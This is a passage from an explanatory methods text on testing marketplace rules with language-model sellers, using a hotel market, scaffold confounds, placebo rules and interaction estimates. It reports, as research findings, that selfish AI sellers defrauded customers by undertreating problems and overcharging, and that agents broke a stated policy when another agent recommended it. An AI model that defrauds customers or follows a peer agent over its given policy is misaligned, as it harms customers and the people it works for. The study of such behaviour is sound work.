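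A conduct rule can also reduce welfare. Suppose a hotel includes late checkout for everyone at a cost of 8 per guest, and some guests value it at 25 and others at 12. If the rule makes late checkout an extra and the hotel charges 25 for it, the guests who value it at 12 go without, and welfare falls by 4 for each of them.

The theory gives more support to a conduct rule meant to protect buyers than to one meant to raise total value. In a model where buyers' values follow a normal distribution, *Commodity Bundling* (1981) finds that selling only packages apparently always leaves buyers worse off than selling the goods separately. Varian reports some examples where bundling raises total welfare and others where it lowers it.

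The hotel simulation does not test one important argument for a conduct rule, that forced packages can protect a seller's market power. In *Tying, Bundled Discounts, and the Death of the Single Monopoly Profit Theory*, Elhauge (2009) argues that when a firm with market power ties a second product to its first, it generally raises its profit and harms both consumers and total welfare, unless the tying brings offsetting efficiencies. He rejects the view of some economists that a monopolist gains nothing from tying because there is only one monopoly profit to collect. Testing his argument would require features that the hotel market lacks, such as rival firms selling breakfast.

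### Which sellers each rule helps with

The examples imply different effects on welfare for different sellers:

| What the seller does | Information rule | Conduct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Knows each buyer's limit and charges it | Neutral, or harmful if a single price loses sales | Neutral, because the seller can charge the same total in parts |
| Guesses each buyer's limit | Helpful if wrong guesses were losing sales, harmful if a single price loses more | Depends on what is in the package |
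| Charges everyone the same and keeps extras optional | Neutral | Neutral |
| Forces in extras worth less than they cost | Does not remove the waste directly | Helpful, unless the new prices lose too many sales |
| Forces in extras worth more than they cost | Little direct effect | Neutral, or harmful if buyers then go without them |

An auditor can turn each row into a script and predict the sign before running it. The third row is a negative control for both rules. If it shows a gain, the software or the scoring has a fault, which the auditor needs to find before moving on to language models.

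Passing these tests shows that the experiment can detect a benefit where one exists, but not that the benefit exists in a real market. Zhu and Chang describe their scripts as instruments, not as realistic models of sellers. The gain of 18.7 depends on the values they assigned and on their decision to let the bundler force in up to two wasteful components, so it isn't an estimate of how much a real marketplace could gain.

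Language-model sellers may not behave like either script. *PrefBench* (2026) tests AI sellers in price negotiations. In its tests, a simple scripted seller earned an average profit of $14,774, while the best of three language models averaged $6,749. The other two earned less than a seller that made random offers.

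## Checking that the AI sellers pursue profit

An AI seller may earn little because it isn't trying to earn more, or because it is trying and failing. If a marketplace rule blocks one way of making money, a seller that pursues profit will look for another, while a seller that only repeats habits from its training may carry on as before. Calling the model "self-interested" in its prompt does not show which kind of seller it is.

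Zhu and Chang call it incentive validity when a seller responds measurably to its stated goal. They look for it with a manipulation check, which tests whether an instruction changes the behaviour it targets. A psychologist who uses a sad film to study how sadness affects spending would first check that the film made people sad. Similarly, researchers can strengthen a seller's instruction to seek profit and see whether it seeks more.

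### Three prompts for the hotel seller

Zhu and Chang compared three prompts for the largest model in the hotel audit, Qwen2.5-14B. One stressed compliance, one was the standard "self-interested" prompt, and one added pressure to make a profit. They ran each prompt twice on each of three guest profiles, for 18 conversations.

| Seller prompt | Profit | Seller's share of the gain | Probing questions per conversation | Welfare |
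|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 25.8 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 92.2 |
| Standard | 57.5 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 103.2 |
| Profit pressure | 33.8 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 94.7 |

The seller earned more with the standard prompt than with the compliance prompt, as expected, but extra pressure then reduced profit from 57.5 to 33.8. The model did react to the pressure by asking more probing questions, which seek information that would help the seller charge more. These rose from 0.17 to 0.83 per conversation, or from one question to five across the six conversations with each prompt.

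Zhu and Chang call this result inconclusive because 18 conversations are too few to rank the prompts. Profit dropped by about 142 units in total over six conversations, which two or three lost sales could explain. Elsewhere in the audit, welfare varied with a standard deviation of about 48 across repeated conversations with the same guest under the same rules. If profit varies as much, the difference between two averages of six conversations has a standard error of about 28, more than the drop of 23.7. The expected rise from 25.8 to 57.5 is only slightly larger than that standard error, so it isn't firm evidence either.

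The information rule also has very little to block if a standard seller asks only one probing question in six conversations. Zhu and Chang suggest that two rounds of questions may not give sellers enough room to exploit buyers, and that using the same model on both sides may make the bargaining milder.

### Prompts that change the talk but not the result

Newer models can also follow an instruction in conversation without earning more. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be nice. Items from the aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had named higher asking prices beforehand. After Anthropic accounted for this, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sale prices. They also had no significant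 effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid.

The agents could follow instructions about style, and one haggled throughout as a cowboy down on his luck. The choice of model made more difference than the instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But employees chose their own instructions, so the instructions were not randomly assigned.

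An instruction can have the opposite of its intended effect. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Each player's prompt included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 cooperated more under the selfish prompt than under the cooperative one whether the payoffs were large or small, and all five models did so when the payoffs were very small. The study does not establish why.

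Stating a seller's incentives in numbers may work better than describing them with adjectives. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents based on nine models. The prompts stated how much value each side would lose from a round of delay. These numbers accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design could explain in how the two sides split the gains. Current models can therefore respond strongly to a stated incentive, at least when the prompt also gives the payoff formulas.

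To separate the effect of a role from the effect of an incentive, *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) compares prompts with and without a persona, and with the payoffs visible or hidden. An agent that follows incentives should move towards the best-paying action once it can see the payoffs, while an agent that follows its role will stay in character even when this costs it money.

### Raising the weight on profit

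Zhu and Chang name three stronger checks but do not run them. One is to give the seller an explicit score and gradually increase the weight on profit:

$$\text{score} = w \times \text{seller profit} + (1-w) \times \text{buyer surplus}$$

Suppose a room costs the hotel 100, and the most that guests will pay is spread evenly between 100 and 200. The seller knows this range but not any individual guest's limit. For weights from 0.5 to 1, the price that maximises the expected score is

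$$p = 100 + 100 \times \frac{2w-1}{3w-1}.$$

| Weight on profit, w | Best price | Guests who book | Profit per guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 125 | 75% | 18.75 |
| 0.75 | 140 | 60% | 24 |
| 1 | 150 | 50% | 25 |

A seller that is trying to increase its score should raise its price at every step. The auditor should look at prices as well as profits, because the last step raises the price by 10 but profit by only 1, and random variation could easily hide such a small change in profit.

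Profit alone also can't show whether a seller asks too little or too much. In this market, prices of 125 and 175 both earn 18.75 per guest. The hotel seller under pressure may have ignored its goal, or pursued it clumsily and driven guests away. Some pressure prompts could encourage sellers to drive buyers away. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) uses a message in which a fictional chief executive threatens to decommission sellers unless they keep healthy profit margins. A seller can protect its margin by refusing deals that would have increased its total profit.

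Adjectives are unreliable steps for a graded test. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, which normally chose a gamble over a safe payment once the prize reached about 125 tokens. Describing the model as "barely risky" changed nothing, but "slightly risky" made it gamble for a prize of only 20 to 25 tokens. The study then put worked examples in the prompt and varied how many of them took the gamble, in five steps from none to all. This had no graded effect on gambling. The same method did have a graded effect in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it and leave both with nothing. A graded response in one task may not carry over to another, so an auditor should run the test in the market under study.

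### Looking for contradictory choices

A seller with a fixed goal should not contradict itself. Suppose a hotel's agent has 60 points to divide between the hotel and a guest, in two tasks:

- In task A, each point is worth 2 to the hotel or 1 to the guest. The agent chooses 20 for the hotel and 50 for the guest.
- In task B, each point is worth 1 to the hotel or 2 to the guest. The agent chooses 50 for the hotel and 20 for the guest.

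In each task, the agent could have obtained the result it chose in the other task for 45 points, with 15 left over. It therefore preferred 20 and 50 to 50 and 20 in task A, and the reverse in task B. No fixed goal that values extra money for either side can explain both choices.

Economists call this a violation of the generalised axiom of revealed preference. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains Afriat's theorem that a set of choices is consistent with maximising some fixed utility exactly when it satisfies this axiom. An index measures how serious the violations are by how far the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. Here they must shrink from 60 points to 45, so the index is 0.75, compared with 1 for consistent choices.

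A consistent agent may still not be pursuing profit. An agent that gave 40 to each side in both tasks would pass the test, but a profit maximiser would take 120 for the hotel in task A and 60 in task B. An agent that answers consistently may also not act on its answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94% of the choices set aside for testing, yet the paper's subtitle reports a gap between utility and behaviour.

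A simpler test is to change the units of the payoffs. If every payoff in a game is multiplied by the same positive number, a player who cares only about payoffs has no reason to change its choices. Han and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and all five models changed how often they cooperated. Grok's rate ranged from 27% to 91%. A hotel auditor could state prices in cents instead of dollars and check that the seller still makes equivalent offers. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the results of consistency tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, so the auditor should use the same model and prompt as in the main experiment.

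### Measuring the profit left behind

The remaining check compares the seller's profit with the most a script could have earned. For the guest in the earlier hotel example, the script sells the room with late checkout for 185 and makes 77. A model that charges 150 for the same package makes 42 and gives up 35, while one that asks for 190 loses the sale and gives up all 77.

However, the script is given each guest's limit, while the model has to infer it. In the market where limits range from 100 to 200, the script earns an average of 50 per guest, while the best single price, set without knowing individual limits, earns 25. A model that earns 20 therefore makes 40% of the script's profit but 80% of the profit from the best single price. The auditor should use a benchmark with the same information as the model, including anything the guest reveals in conversation.

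*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much profit 11 models from four companies missed. Each model chose products and prices for 24 simulated customers, with three programmed rivals and the goal of maximising total profit. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the optimum, but even at its highest effort setting it earned only 32.1% of what a seller could have made knowing every customer's preferences and the rivals' offers. It gave up $3,628 by charging too little on the sales it won and another $2,678 by losing sales it could have won.

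These shortfalls reflect skill as well as motive. With the same goal, GPT-5.4 earned $266 with its reasoning effort set to none and $1,936 at high effort. A simple learning program that saw only whether it had won each sale earned $1,426, beating six of the 11 models in their basic versions. Forgone profit is therefore most informative alongside the graded test. A seller that raises its prices as the weight on profit increases, but still earns far less than it could, is probably trying to make a profit but doing it badly. If a seller's prices don't respond to the weight, there is little reason to think it is pursuing profit at all.

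### One sentence in a seller's prompt

Erlei and Meub show how much can depend on the seller's assigned goal. In their market for expert services, four sellers compete for four customers. Each customer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and gains 10 if a seller solves it. A major treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a minor treatment costs 2 and solves only a small one. Only the seller knows which problem a customer has, so the seller can undertreat a big problem, overtreat a small one, or charge the major price for a minor treatment.

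The sellers had one of four objectives: to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between seller and customer, to maximise the two sides' total payoff, or no stated objective. Erlei and Meub combined these with three sets of market rules:

- No restrictions.
- Verifiability, which lets customers see which treatment they received, so the seller has to charge the matching price.
- Liability, which requires the seller to solve the problem.

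They ran 50 one-shot markets for each of the 12 combinations. They also ran 15 markets of 16 rounds each for every combination without liability, both with and without reputation. With reputation, customers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before.

In one-shot markets without restrictions, sellers with a selfish objective or no objective always intended to give the minor treatment and charge the major price. The fairness and total-payoff objectives removed most of this fraud. Customers avoided every kind of seller except those maximising the total payoff, whose prices were very low. Liability led all customers to enter the market, whatever the sellers' objective.

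The objective mattered just as much in the repeated markets. Without verifiability or reputation, sellers with the selfish objective undertreated 100% of the big problems they handled, and sellers with no objective undertreated 99.8%. The rate was 1.7% under the fairness objective and 6.4% under the total payoff objective. It was 73% for human sellers in a laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011).

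The next table shows each repeated market's efficiency, the share of the possible gain over no trade that it achieved. The human figures come from the 2011 experiment, in which sellers as well as customers earned something by staying out.

| Sellers | Neither | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 13% | 14% | 34% | 46% |
| AI, own payoff | 50% | 19% | 20% | 35% |
| AI, no objective | 47% | 78% | 9% | 50% |
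| AI, fairness | 89% | 85% | 75% | 83% |
| AI, total payoff | 87% | 85% | 95% | 84% |

Without verifiability, reputation raised efficiency from 47% to 78% when the sellers had no objective, but lowered it from 50% to 19% when their prompt told them to maximise their own payoff. A marketplace operator testing reputation could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on one sentence in the prompt. Among people, reputation reduced fraud somewhat but barely changed efficiency.

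Verifiability raised efficiency in the human experiment, with or without reputation. In the AI markets without reputation, it lowered efficiency from 50% to 20% with selfish sellers and from 47% to 9% with sellers given no objective. With reputation, verifiability raised efficiency with selfish sellers but lowered it with sellers given no objective. In theory, verifiability works because customers can infer a seller's incentives from its prices. A seller that charges 3 for the minor treatment and 7 for the major one earns 1 either way, so it has no reason to cheat. But in the AI markets without reputation, the selfish sellers that attracted customers charged about 2.7 and 4.8 on average. At those prices they lost money on every major treatment, and they undertreated 97% of big problems. The customers responded to low prices without considering that those prices gave sellers a reason to undertreat.

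In all four kinds of repeated market, the selfish sellers also earned less than sellers with no objective. With neither reputation nor verifiability, for instance, they earned 1.31 per round instead of 2.04. Competition could explain the difference, because prices fall when all four sellers try harder to win customers. An auditor can avoid this problem by changing one seller's prompt at a time. The hotel audit found a similar drop in profit, but competition can't explain that one because the hotel market has only one seller.

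### Holding out for one more cent

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, 11 buyers and 11 sellers trade in an auction with the goal of maximising profit. Each can trade once in each of five rounds. Software repeatedly picks a random trader that hasn't yet traded that round and lets it post a price, up to 300 times a round. A new offer must improve on the best existing one from the same side, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. The study repeated the experiment ten times for each of three models. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest round average.

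| Model | Share of possible gains achieved | Trades per round (6 in equilibrium) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36–67% | 2.2–3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58–83% | 3.3–5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79–91% | 5.5–6.2 |

GPT-5.4 did worst because its agents usually improved their offers by one cent at a time and waited for the gap between buyers and sellers to close. This protects the profit on each trade but reduces total profit. For example, a seller with a minimum price of $1 that sees a bid of $1.80 could accept it and earn 80 cents. If the seller instead lowers its asking price by a cent and the round ends, it earns nothing.

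The prompt may have contributed, because it told sellers to get the highest possible price as well as to maximise profit, and it mentioned a cap on orders without giving the number. GPT-5.4 mini achieved more of the gains than the larger models, though the study was not designed to test the effect of size. Even its prices had a typical deviation of 11.7% from the equilibrium price in the last round, compared with 3.5% in the 1962 experiment with people that the study replicates.

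A rule that made traders improve their offers by at least ten cents might help GPT-5.4 a lot. But it would do so by correcting this model's habit, and it might do little for traders who already weigh a better price against the risk of not trading.

### When actual behaviour is enough

A platform could object that it doesn't need its sellers to maximise profit. If it hosts GPT-5.4 agents with a known prompt, it needs to know how those agents respond to a rule, including their habits and mistakes. A minimum price step that gets them to trade is useful even if they aren't pursuing profit.

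This is a good argument for a platform that supplies the agents itself, as Anthropic did in Project Deal. The result then holds for those models and prompts, and the platform should describe it that way. Zhu and Chang also allow a study that fails the incentive check to report how its models behaved, but not to present the result as a policy's effect on strategic sellers. Such a study could say "Average welfare was higher with both rules for Qwen2.5-14B sellers using this prompt", but not "The rules protect guests from sellers who seek to exploit them".

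The description is less useful on a platform where merchants bring their own agents, because merchants can switch models, rewrite prompts or pay for more reasoning. In the market that Ahmed and colleagues built, more reasoning raised GPT-5.4's profit more than sevenfold. The platform would have to repeat its test after such changes, and a merchant who loses money under a rule has a reason to make them.

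## Separating the rule from the software around it

Even when sellers pursue profit, a market may do better under a rule because the arm with the rule runs on better software, not because of the rule itself. The arms with rules had better software in the first version of the hotel audit. In the arm without rules, Zhu and Chang gave the seller a schema that allowed only one package at one price, which the buyer had to accept or refuse whole. Sellers under the two rules could offer a base package and separately priced extras, and code picked the extras that left the buyer best off. The comparison changed the rules, the offer schema and the chooser at once, so it could not show which of them raised welfare.

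### One offer in two formats

The guest from the earlier example values a room at 180, late checkout at 25 and breakfast at 12. These cost the hotel 100, 8 and 18, and the guest's outside option is worth 20. Suppose the seller wants 160 for the room and 20 for each of the other two items.

| Format | What the guest does | Buyer surplus | Seller profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One package at 200 | Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
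| Room at 160, each extra at 20 | Books the room and late checkout | 5 | 72 | 77 |

The package is worth 217 to the guest, so paying 200 would leave only 17, less than the outside option. When the seller lists the same items separately at the same prices, the guest takes the room and late checkout and skips breakfast. Welfare rises by 77, though no rule restricts the seller in either case.

The gap is smaller if the package sells. With the room at 150, the guest accepts the package at 190 and welfare is 71, compared with 77 when the items are sold separately. A seller that knew the guest's values would leave breakfast out of the package, and the two formats would do equally well. Separate pricing therefore adds the most value when sellers put together poor packages.

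### The same software in every arm

Zhu and Chang then reran the experiment with the same schema and chooser in every arm. After the parser extracted the seller's offer, only two switches, one for each rule, could change what the buyer saw. They kept the same models and 30 guest profiles, and ran one generation per profile in each arm.

| Parameters | Change in welfare, first version | Change in welfare, shared software | 95% interval, shared software |
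|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | -8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | -13.9 | -26.2 to -5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | -1.5 to 56.6 |

Zhu and Chang computed the intervals with the bootstrap. They drew 30 profiles at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and averaged the change in welfare across them. They did this 20,000 times, and each interval contains the middle 95% of the averages.

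The gain shrank by 92% for the smallest model and became a loss for the middle one. It stayed positive for the largest, but its interval includes zero. The middle model's interval lies entirely below zero, but Zhu and Chang do not conclude that the rules reduce welfare, because the sign of the effect varies with model size and they ran each conversation only once. The rerun also used new conversations, so chance explains some of the difference between the two versions.

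Newer models' scores also depend on the software around them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro with one scaffold and 55.4% with another, and that papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances in a model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same safety questions to leading models in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and scores on several benchmarks differed by about 5 to 20 points. Each form had its own scoring method, so the question format and the scoring changed together, as the schema and chooser did in the hotel audit.

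Gringras also found a fault that nobody would have seen in the final scores. One scaffold split each question among several copies of the model, but its code left the multiple-choice options out of most of the pieces. Measured safety fell by 7.3 points on average. An auditor should therefore read the exact text that agents received in each arm, as well as the code that produced it.

### Testing each rule alone

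An ablation removes one part of a treatment at a time to find out which part matters. The hotel audit's Info and Conduct arms do this for the two rules. For the largest model, the effects that Zhu and Chang report imply these averages:

| Arm | Average welfare | Change from None |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105.4 | |
| Info | 101.9 | -3.5 |
| Conduct | 97.0 | -8.4 |
| Both | 129.3 | +23.8 |

(The last row differs by 0.1 because of rounding.) Each rule by itself lowered welfare. If their effects simply added up, the Both arm would average 93.5, but it averaged 129.3. The difference is called the interaction:

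$$I = W_{\text{Both}} - W_{\text{Info}} - W_{\text{Conduct}} + W_{\text{None}} = 35.8$$

Zhu and Chang noticed the interaction only after seeing the results, so it doesn't establish that the rules complement each other. Perhaps a seller that can't ask about a guest's budget sets the price of a large package too high, and the conduct rule limits the damage by keeping the package small, but people can find a plausible reason for almost any pattern after seeing it.

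The booking counts behind it are also small. Completion rose from 0.77 in the None arm (23 of 30 guests) to 0.90 in the Both arm (27 of 30). The average sale in the None arm was worth 137.5, so four more bookings add 18.3 per guest, or 77% of the total gain of 23.8. The other 5.5 comes from a small rise in the average sale, to 143.6. The interaction of 35.8 per guest totals 1,074 over 30 guests, or roughly the value of eight bookings across the 120 conversations in the four arms.

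An interaction is also harder to measure than a difference between two arms, because it combines four noisy averages instead of two. If the averages have independent errors with equal variance, the interaction has twice the variance of the difference, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large. The interval for Both minus None implies a standard error of about 15, so the interaction's would be about 21. The estimate would then be 1.7 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of about 2. Zhu and Chang also had three chances to find an interaction, one for each model size, and the other two estimates were -2.5 and -0.3.

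This is a reason to test the interaction before acting on it. A proper test would specify the interaction in advance, use new guests, and run several conversations for each guest in all four arms.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Comparing two arms removes some errors automatically. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, set out a model by Perkowski (2025) that shows which ones. Perkowski wrote it for experiments in which language models stand in for people, but it also fits a simulated market. Let $Y_i(Z)$ be the welfare that guest i's encounter would produce in a faultless experiment, with the rule off (Z = 0) or on (Z = 1). The measured welfare is

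$$\hat{Y}_i(Z) = Y_i(Z) + \eta_i + \beta_Z + \xi_i(Z)$$

Here $\eta_i$ is an error that affects guest i equally in both arms, $\beta_Z$ is an error tied to one arm, and $\xi_i(Z)$ is random noise that averages zero. Subtracting one arm from the other and averaging over guests gives

$$\text{measured effect} = \text{true effect} + (\beta_1 - \beta_0)$$

The guest's own error cancels, but the arm's error cancels only if it is the same in both arms. Perkowski calls this condition the treatment-invariant simulation assumption. In the first hotel experiment, the better schema and chooser were part of $\beta_1$. If the corrected figure of +7.2 for the smallest model is exactly right, the schema and chooser added 80.2 to the measured effect. More guests and conversations would have reduced the noise but not the added 80.2.

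This kind of bias can exist even when the errors average zero over the whole dataset. If the software inflates welfare by 5 with the rule and deflates it by 5 without the rule, the average error is zero but the measured effect is 10 too high. Hullman and colleagues cite simulations by Egami and colleagues in which a language model labelled data with 90% accuracy, yet an estimate based on its labels was off by about 30%.

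An error shared by both arms can also fail to cancel if the arms magnify it differently. Perkowski's second model multiplies the two errors instead of adding them, which makes the bias

$$E[\eta_i(\beta_1 - \beta_0)]$$

Suppose the researchers overvalue every guest's room by 10. The mistake affects the result only when a guest books, so with completion rates of 0.77 and 0.90, it adds an average of 7.7 per guest in one arm and 9.0 in the other. The measured effect is then 1.3 too high, even if both arms run identical software. A mistake in the outside options would work the same way.

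### Prompts that change more than the rule

If the seller's prompt states the rule, arms that share the same code still aren't fully equal, because language models also react to the prompt's wording and length. Zhicheng Lin (2027) calls such differences between conditions "prompt confounding" in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for psychologists.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how misleading this can be. When they switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, though the first rate alone would have looked like evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

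Yang and colleagues then re-examined an earlier study of medical advice, using two Llama models from 2024. They compared each edit to the patient's gender or the writing style with a rewording that changed a similar share of the text. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant difference, all for one colourful writing style on the smaller model.

In 14 of 24 cases, the edit changed the answers more than repeating the same question did, but in 12 of those 14, it had no more effect than a rewording. Researchers could therefore repeat a market experiment many times, find a reliable difference between two prompts, and still not know whether the rule's content caused it.

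The amount of rewording also matters. On one question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as Yang and colleagues increased the share of changed text from 5% to 60%. Their test can detect real effects. When they asked whether the patient was male, switching the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers. But the test can be too strict because a rewording may subtly change the meaning, so a rule that does no better than a rewording may still have a small effect.

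A prompt can also change the simulated customer. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a language model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach uses technical language about exercise, the model may start to answer as a serious athlete would, while with the other coach it may answer as someone less active would. The two conversations then differ in the client as well as the coach.

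Lin and colleagues detect this by asking the simulated person about traits that the treatment cannot affect, such as race or citizenship. They call these negative control outcomes, and compare the answers in the two arms using the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z \left|P(z \mid \text{arm 1}) - P(z \mid \text{arm 0})\right|$$

If 60% of the simulated guests in one arm are travelling for work and 45% in the other, the distance is 0.15. Chance alone produces a distance above zero in a small sample, so the auditor should compare the 0.15 with the distance between two batches from the same arm.

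Most of the models Lin and colleagues tested shifted substantially, both in an opinion survey and in conversations with an agent that praised or criticised a book or film. The two oldest and smallest models shifted very little in the film conversations. Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be more prone to the problem because they are better at inferring who would be having a given conversation.

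Their remedy is to add more traits to the simulated person's profile. After the treatment, they ask the simulated person about further traits, randomly choose the answers from one of the two arms, and add those answers to the profile in both. They repeat this until the distance is small. Adding generic traits such as income and region sometimes increased the shift, while adding traits related to the topic usually reduced it. The method had little effect on one model, GPT-OSS-20B, and each added trait risks making the simulated population narrower.

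Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found a similar problem with prices. They asked GPT-4o mini whether it would buy each of 40 grocery products at 11 prices. When they raised the price, the model also answered as if the customer had paid more last time and competing products cost more. Its average demand first rose with price and then fell, whereas demand among nearly 1,000 human participants fell as prices rose. Stating the competing price in the prompt can help, but the model may give that price more weight than a shopper would.

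Telling the model how the experiment varied the price produced better results. This suits a study that predicts human demand, but it is riskier in a market test, because a seller agent told that it is in an experiment may behave differently than it would in a real marketplace.

The hotel audit is partly protected from changes in the simulated customer, because code decides whether to book and the buyer's model can influence only the offer. In a market like Ng and Shen's, where the model decides, a change in the character it plays could alter the decision directly. To check for such changes, an auditor could copy each finished conversation and ask the buyer's model in the copy why the guest is travelling; the answers should not depend on the rule.

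### Building a fair comparison

The auditor should start with one schema, one chooser, one parser and the same number of rounds and permitted retries in every arm, and then apply the rules as switches after parsing, as Zhu and Chang recommend. The code behind a switch still needs careful thought. Suppose a seller offers the guest in the example a room with compulsory breakfast for 170. Without the conduct rule, the guest accepts and welfare is 54. With the rule, the code has to turn breakfast into an extra and decide what happens to the price:

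- If the room stays at 170, the guest refuses it and welfare is zero.
- If the code takes off breakfast's cost of 18, the guest books the room for 152, declines breakfast and welfare is 60.

The rule's measured effect is -54 or +6, depending on one line of code. Asking the seller for a new offer avoids this choice, but gives the model an extra attempt in only one arm of the experiment. Researchers should report which method they used and, if possible, try another.

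A scripted seller can serve as a negative control for the software if the auditor switches every rule off in both arms. The script should be crude, because the profit maximiser picks the best package in either format and so would not have revealed the fault in the first hotel experiment. A script that offers every item at cost plus 10% would have revealed it, since welfare for the guest in the example would be 71 with the single package and 77 with separate items.

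### A placebo rule

A placebo rule has the same form as the real one but no content that should matter. Junru Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, used the same idea to study how AI agents influence each other. An agent about to act received a colleague's real recommendation, a neutral message in the same format, or no message. Zhu generated the earlier steps once and reused them in all three conditions. The agents broke the stated policy in 21.4% of cases with the real message, 5.0% with the neutral one and 1.0% with none. Receiving any message in that format accounts for about 4 percentage points of the increase, and the content of the real one for about 16. Zhu built the tasks for this study, so the figures don't show how often such violations happen in practice.

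In the hotel market, a placebo for the information rule could forbid questions about the guest's favourite colour and the weather. It should be about as long as the real rule, appear in the same place in the prompt and use the same blocking software. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control, an unrelated reminder about as long as the one being tested. If welfare averages 100 with no rule, 108 with the placebo and 112 with the real rule, only 4 of the 12 units gained under the real rule come from what it forbids.

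The placebo may also need to interrupt the seller as often as the real rule does. If a blocked question uses up one of the seller's two rounds, the real rule shortens the conversation as well as hiding the budget. The placebo would almost never shorten it, because sellers rarely ask about the weather. The auditor can add an arm that randomly blocks as many harmless questions as the real rule blocks budget questions.

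Reusing the early part of a conversation works well for the conduct rule. The auditor can generate the two rounds of questions once, then have the seller make its offer from that transcript both with and without the rule. This removes chance differences in the questioning, but it also misses any effect the rule would have had on the seller's questions. Reusing the transcript can't work for the information rule, which applies from the first question.

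### Crossing the rule with the software

A shared scaffold gives a fair comparison, but the result may hold only for that scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) shows that differences between models disappear when the surrounding software makes all the critical decisions. Similarly, if every seller can list extras separately and code declines the bad ones, there may be little left for the conduct rule to improve.

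The solution is to test the rule in each format. Take the guest in the example again, with prices of 160 for the room and 20 for each extra. Assume that the seller puts everything into the package when it has to state a single price, and lists the extras separately when it can. Welfare is then:

| Format | Without the conduct rule | With the conduct rule | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One package | 0 | 60 | +60 |
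| Base and extras | 77 | 77 | 0 |

In the single-package format, the rule forces the seller to offer the room alone, and the guest accepts it. The rule is worth 60 in this format and nothing when extras are sold separately. The first hotel experiment tested only two of these four cells: a single package without rules, and separate extras with rules. In this example, comparing those two cells would show a gain of 77.

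Zhicheng Lin recommends crossing content with presentation for the same reason. Gringras tested multiple-choice and open-ended questions with and without a scaffold that gave the whole question to three copies of a model and combined their answers. In the multiple-choice format, 772 of 1,100 answers were safe or correct with the scaffold, and the same number were without it. In the open-ended format, the figures were 837 with the scaffold and 843 without. Switching to open-ended questions therefore raised the score by about 6 percentage points, while the scaffold made almost no difference.

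If testing every rule in every format costs too much, repeating the experiment in a second format is still informative. Liang and Xu let their negotiating agents send messages along with formal offers, then repeated the experiment with formal offers only. The main patterns persisted, so free conversation did not cause them.

### When the format is the policy

A marketplace may want to change the format itself, for example by making hotels price every extra separately. The format is then part of the treatment, and holding it fixed would remove what the platform wants to test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes a similar distinction for benchmarks, where a study of a model should vary the scaffold but a study of a complete product can treat the scaffold as part of what it measures.

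The first hotel experiment could be read as a test of a package containing a new offer form, new buyer software and two rules. Zhu and Chang say that researchers who can't separate such changes should name them all as part of the intervention. The claim would then be that the whole package raised welfare, not that the guardrails did.

For a platform, the separate offer form may be the more interesting result. If the arm with both rules performed equally well in the two versions of the experiment, the new form and chooser alone raised welfare by about 80 for the smallest model, 49 for the middle one and 5 for the largest. A platform might then get most of the benefit without restricting what sellers can ask. Those figures come from separate runs, so the platform should test this directly by comparing the two forms without any rules.

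It should also test the form with different buyers, because customers may not use software that finds the best combination of extras. A guest whose agent accepts every extra would pay 200 for the room, late checkout and breakfast, and be 3 worse off than with the outside option. In the single-package format, the same agent might have compared the total with the outside option and refused.

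## Repeating runs and counting the right units

The corrected hotel experiment gave every arm the same software, but Zhu and Chang ran only one conversation per guest in each arm. A second conversation with the same guest could have ended differently, so some of each guest's measured gain or loss was luck.

Results in a simulated market vary for three reasons:

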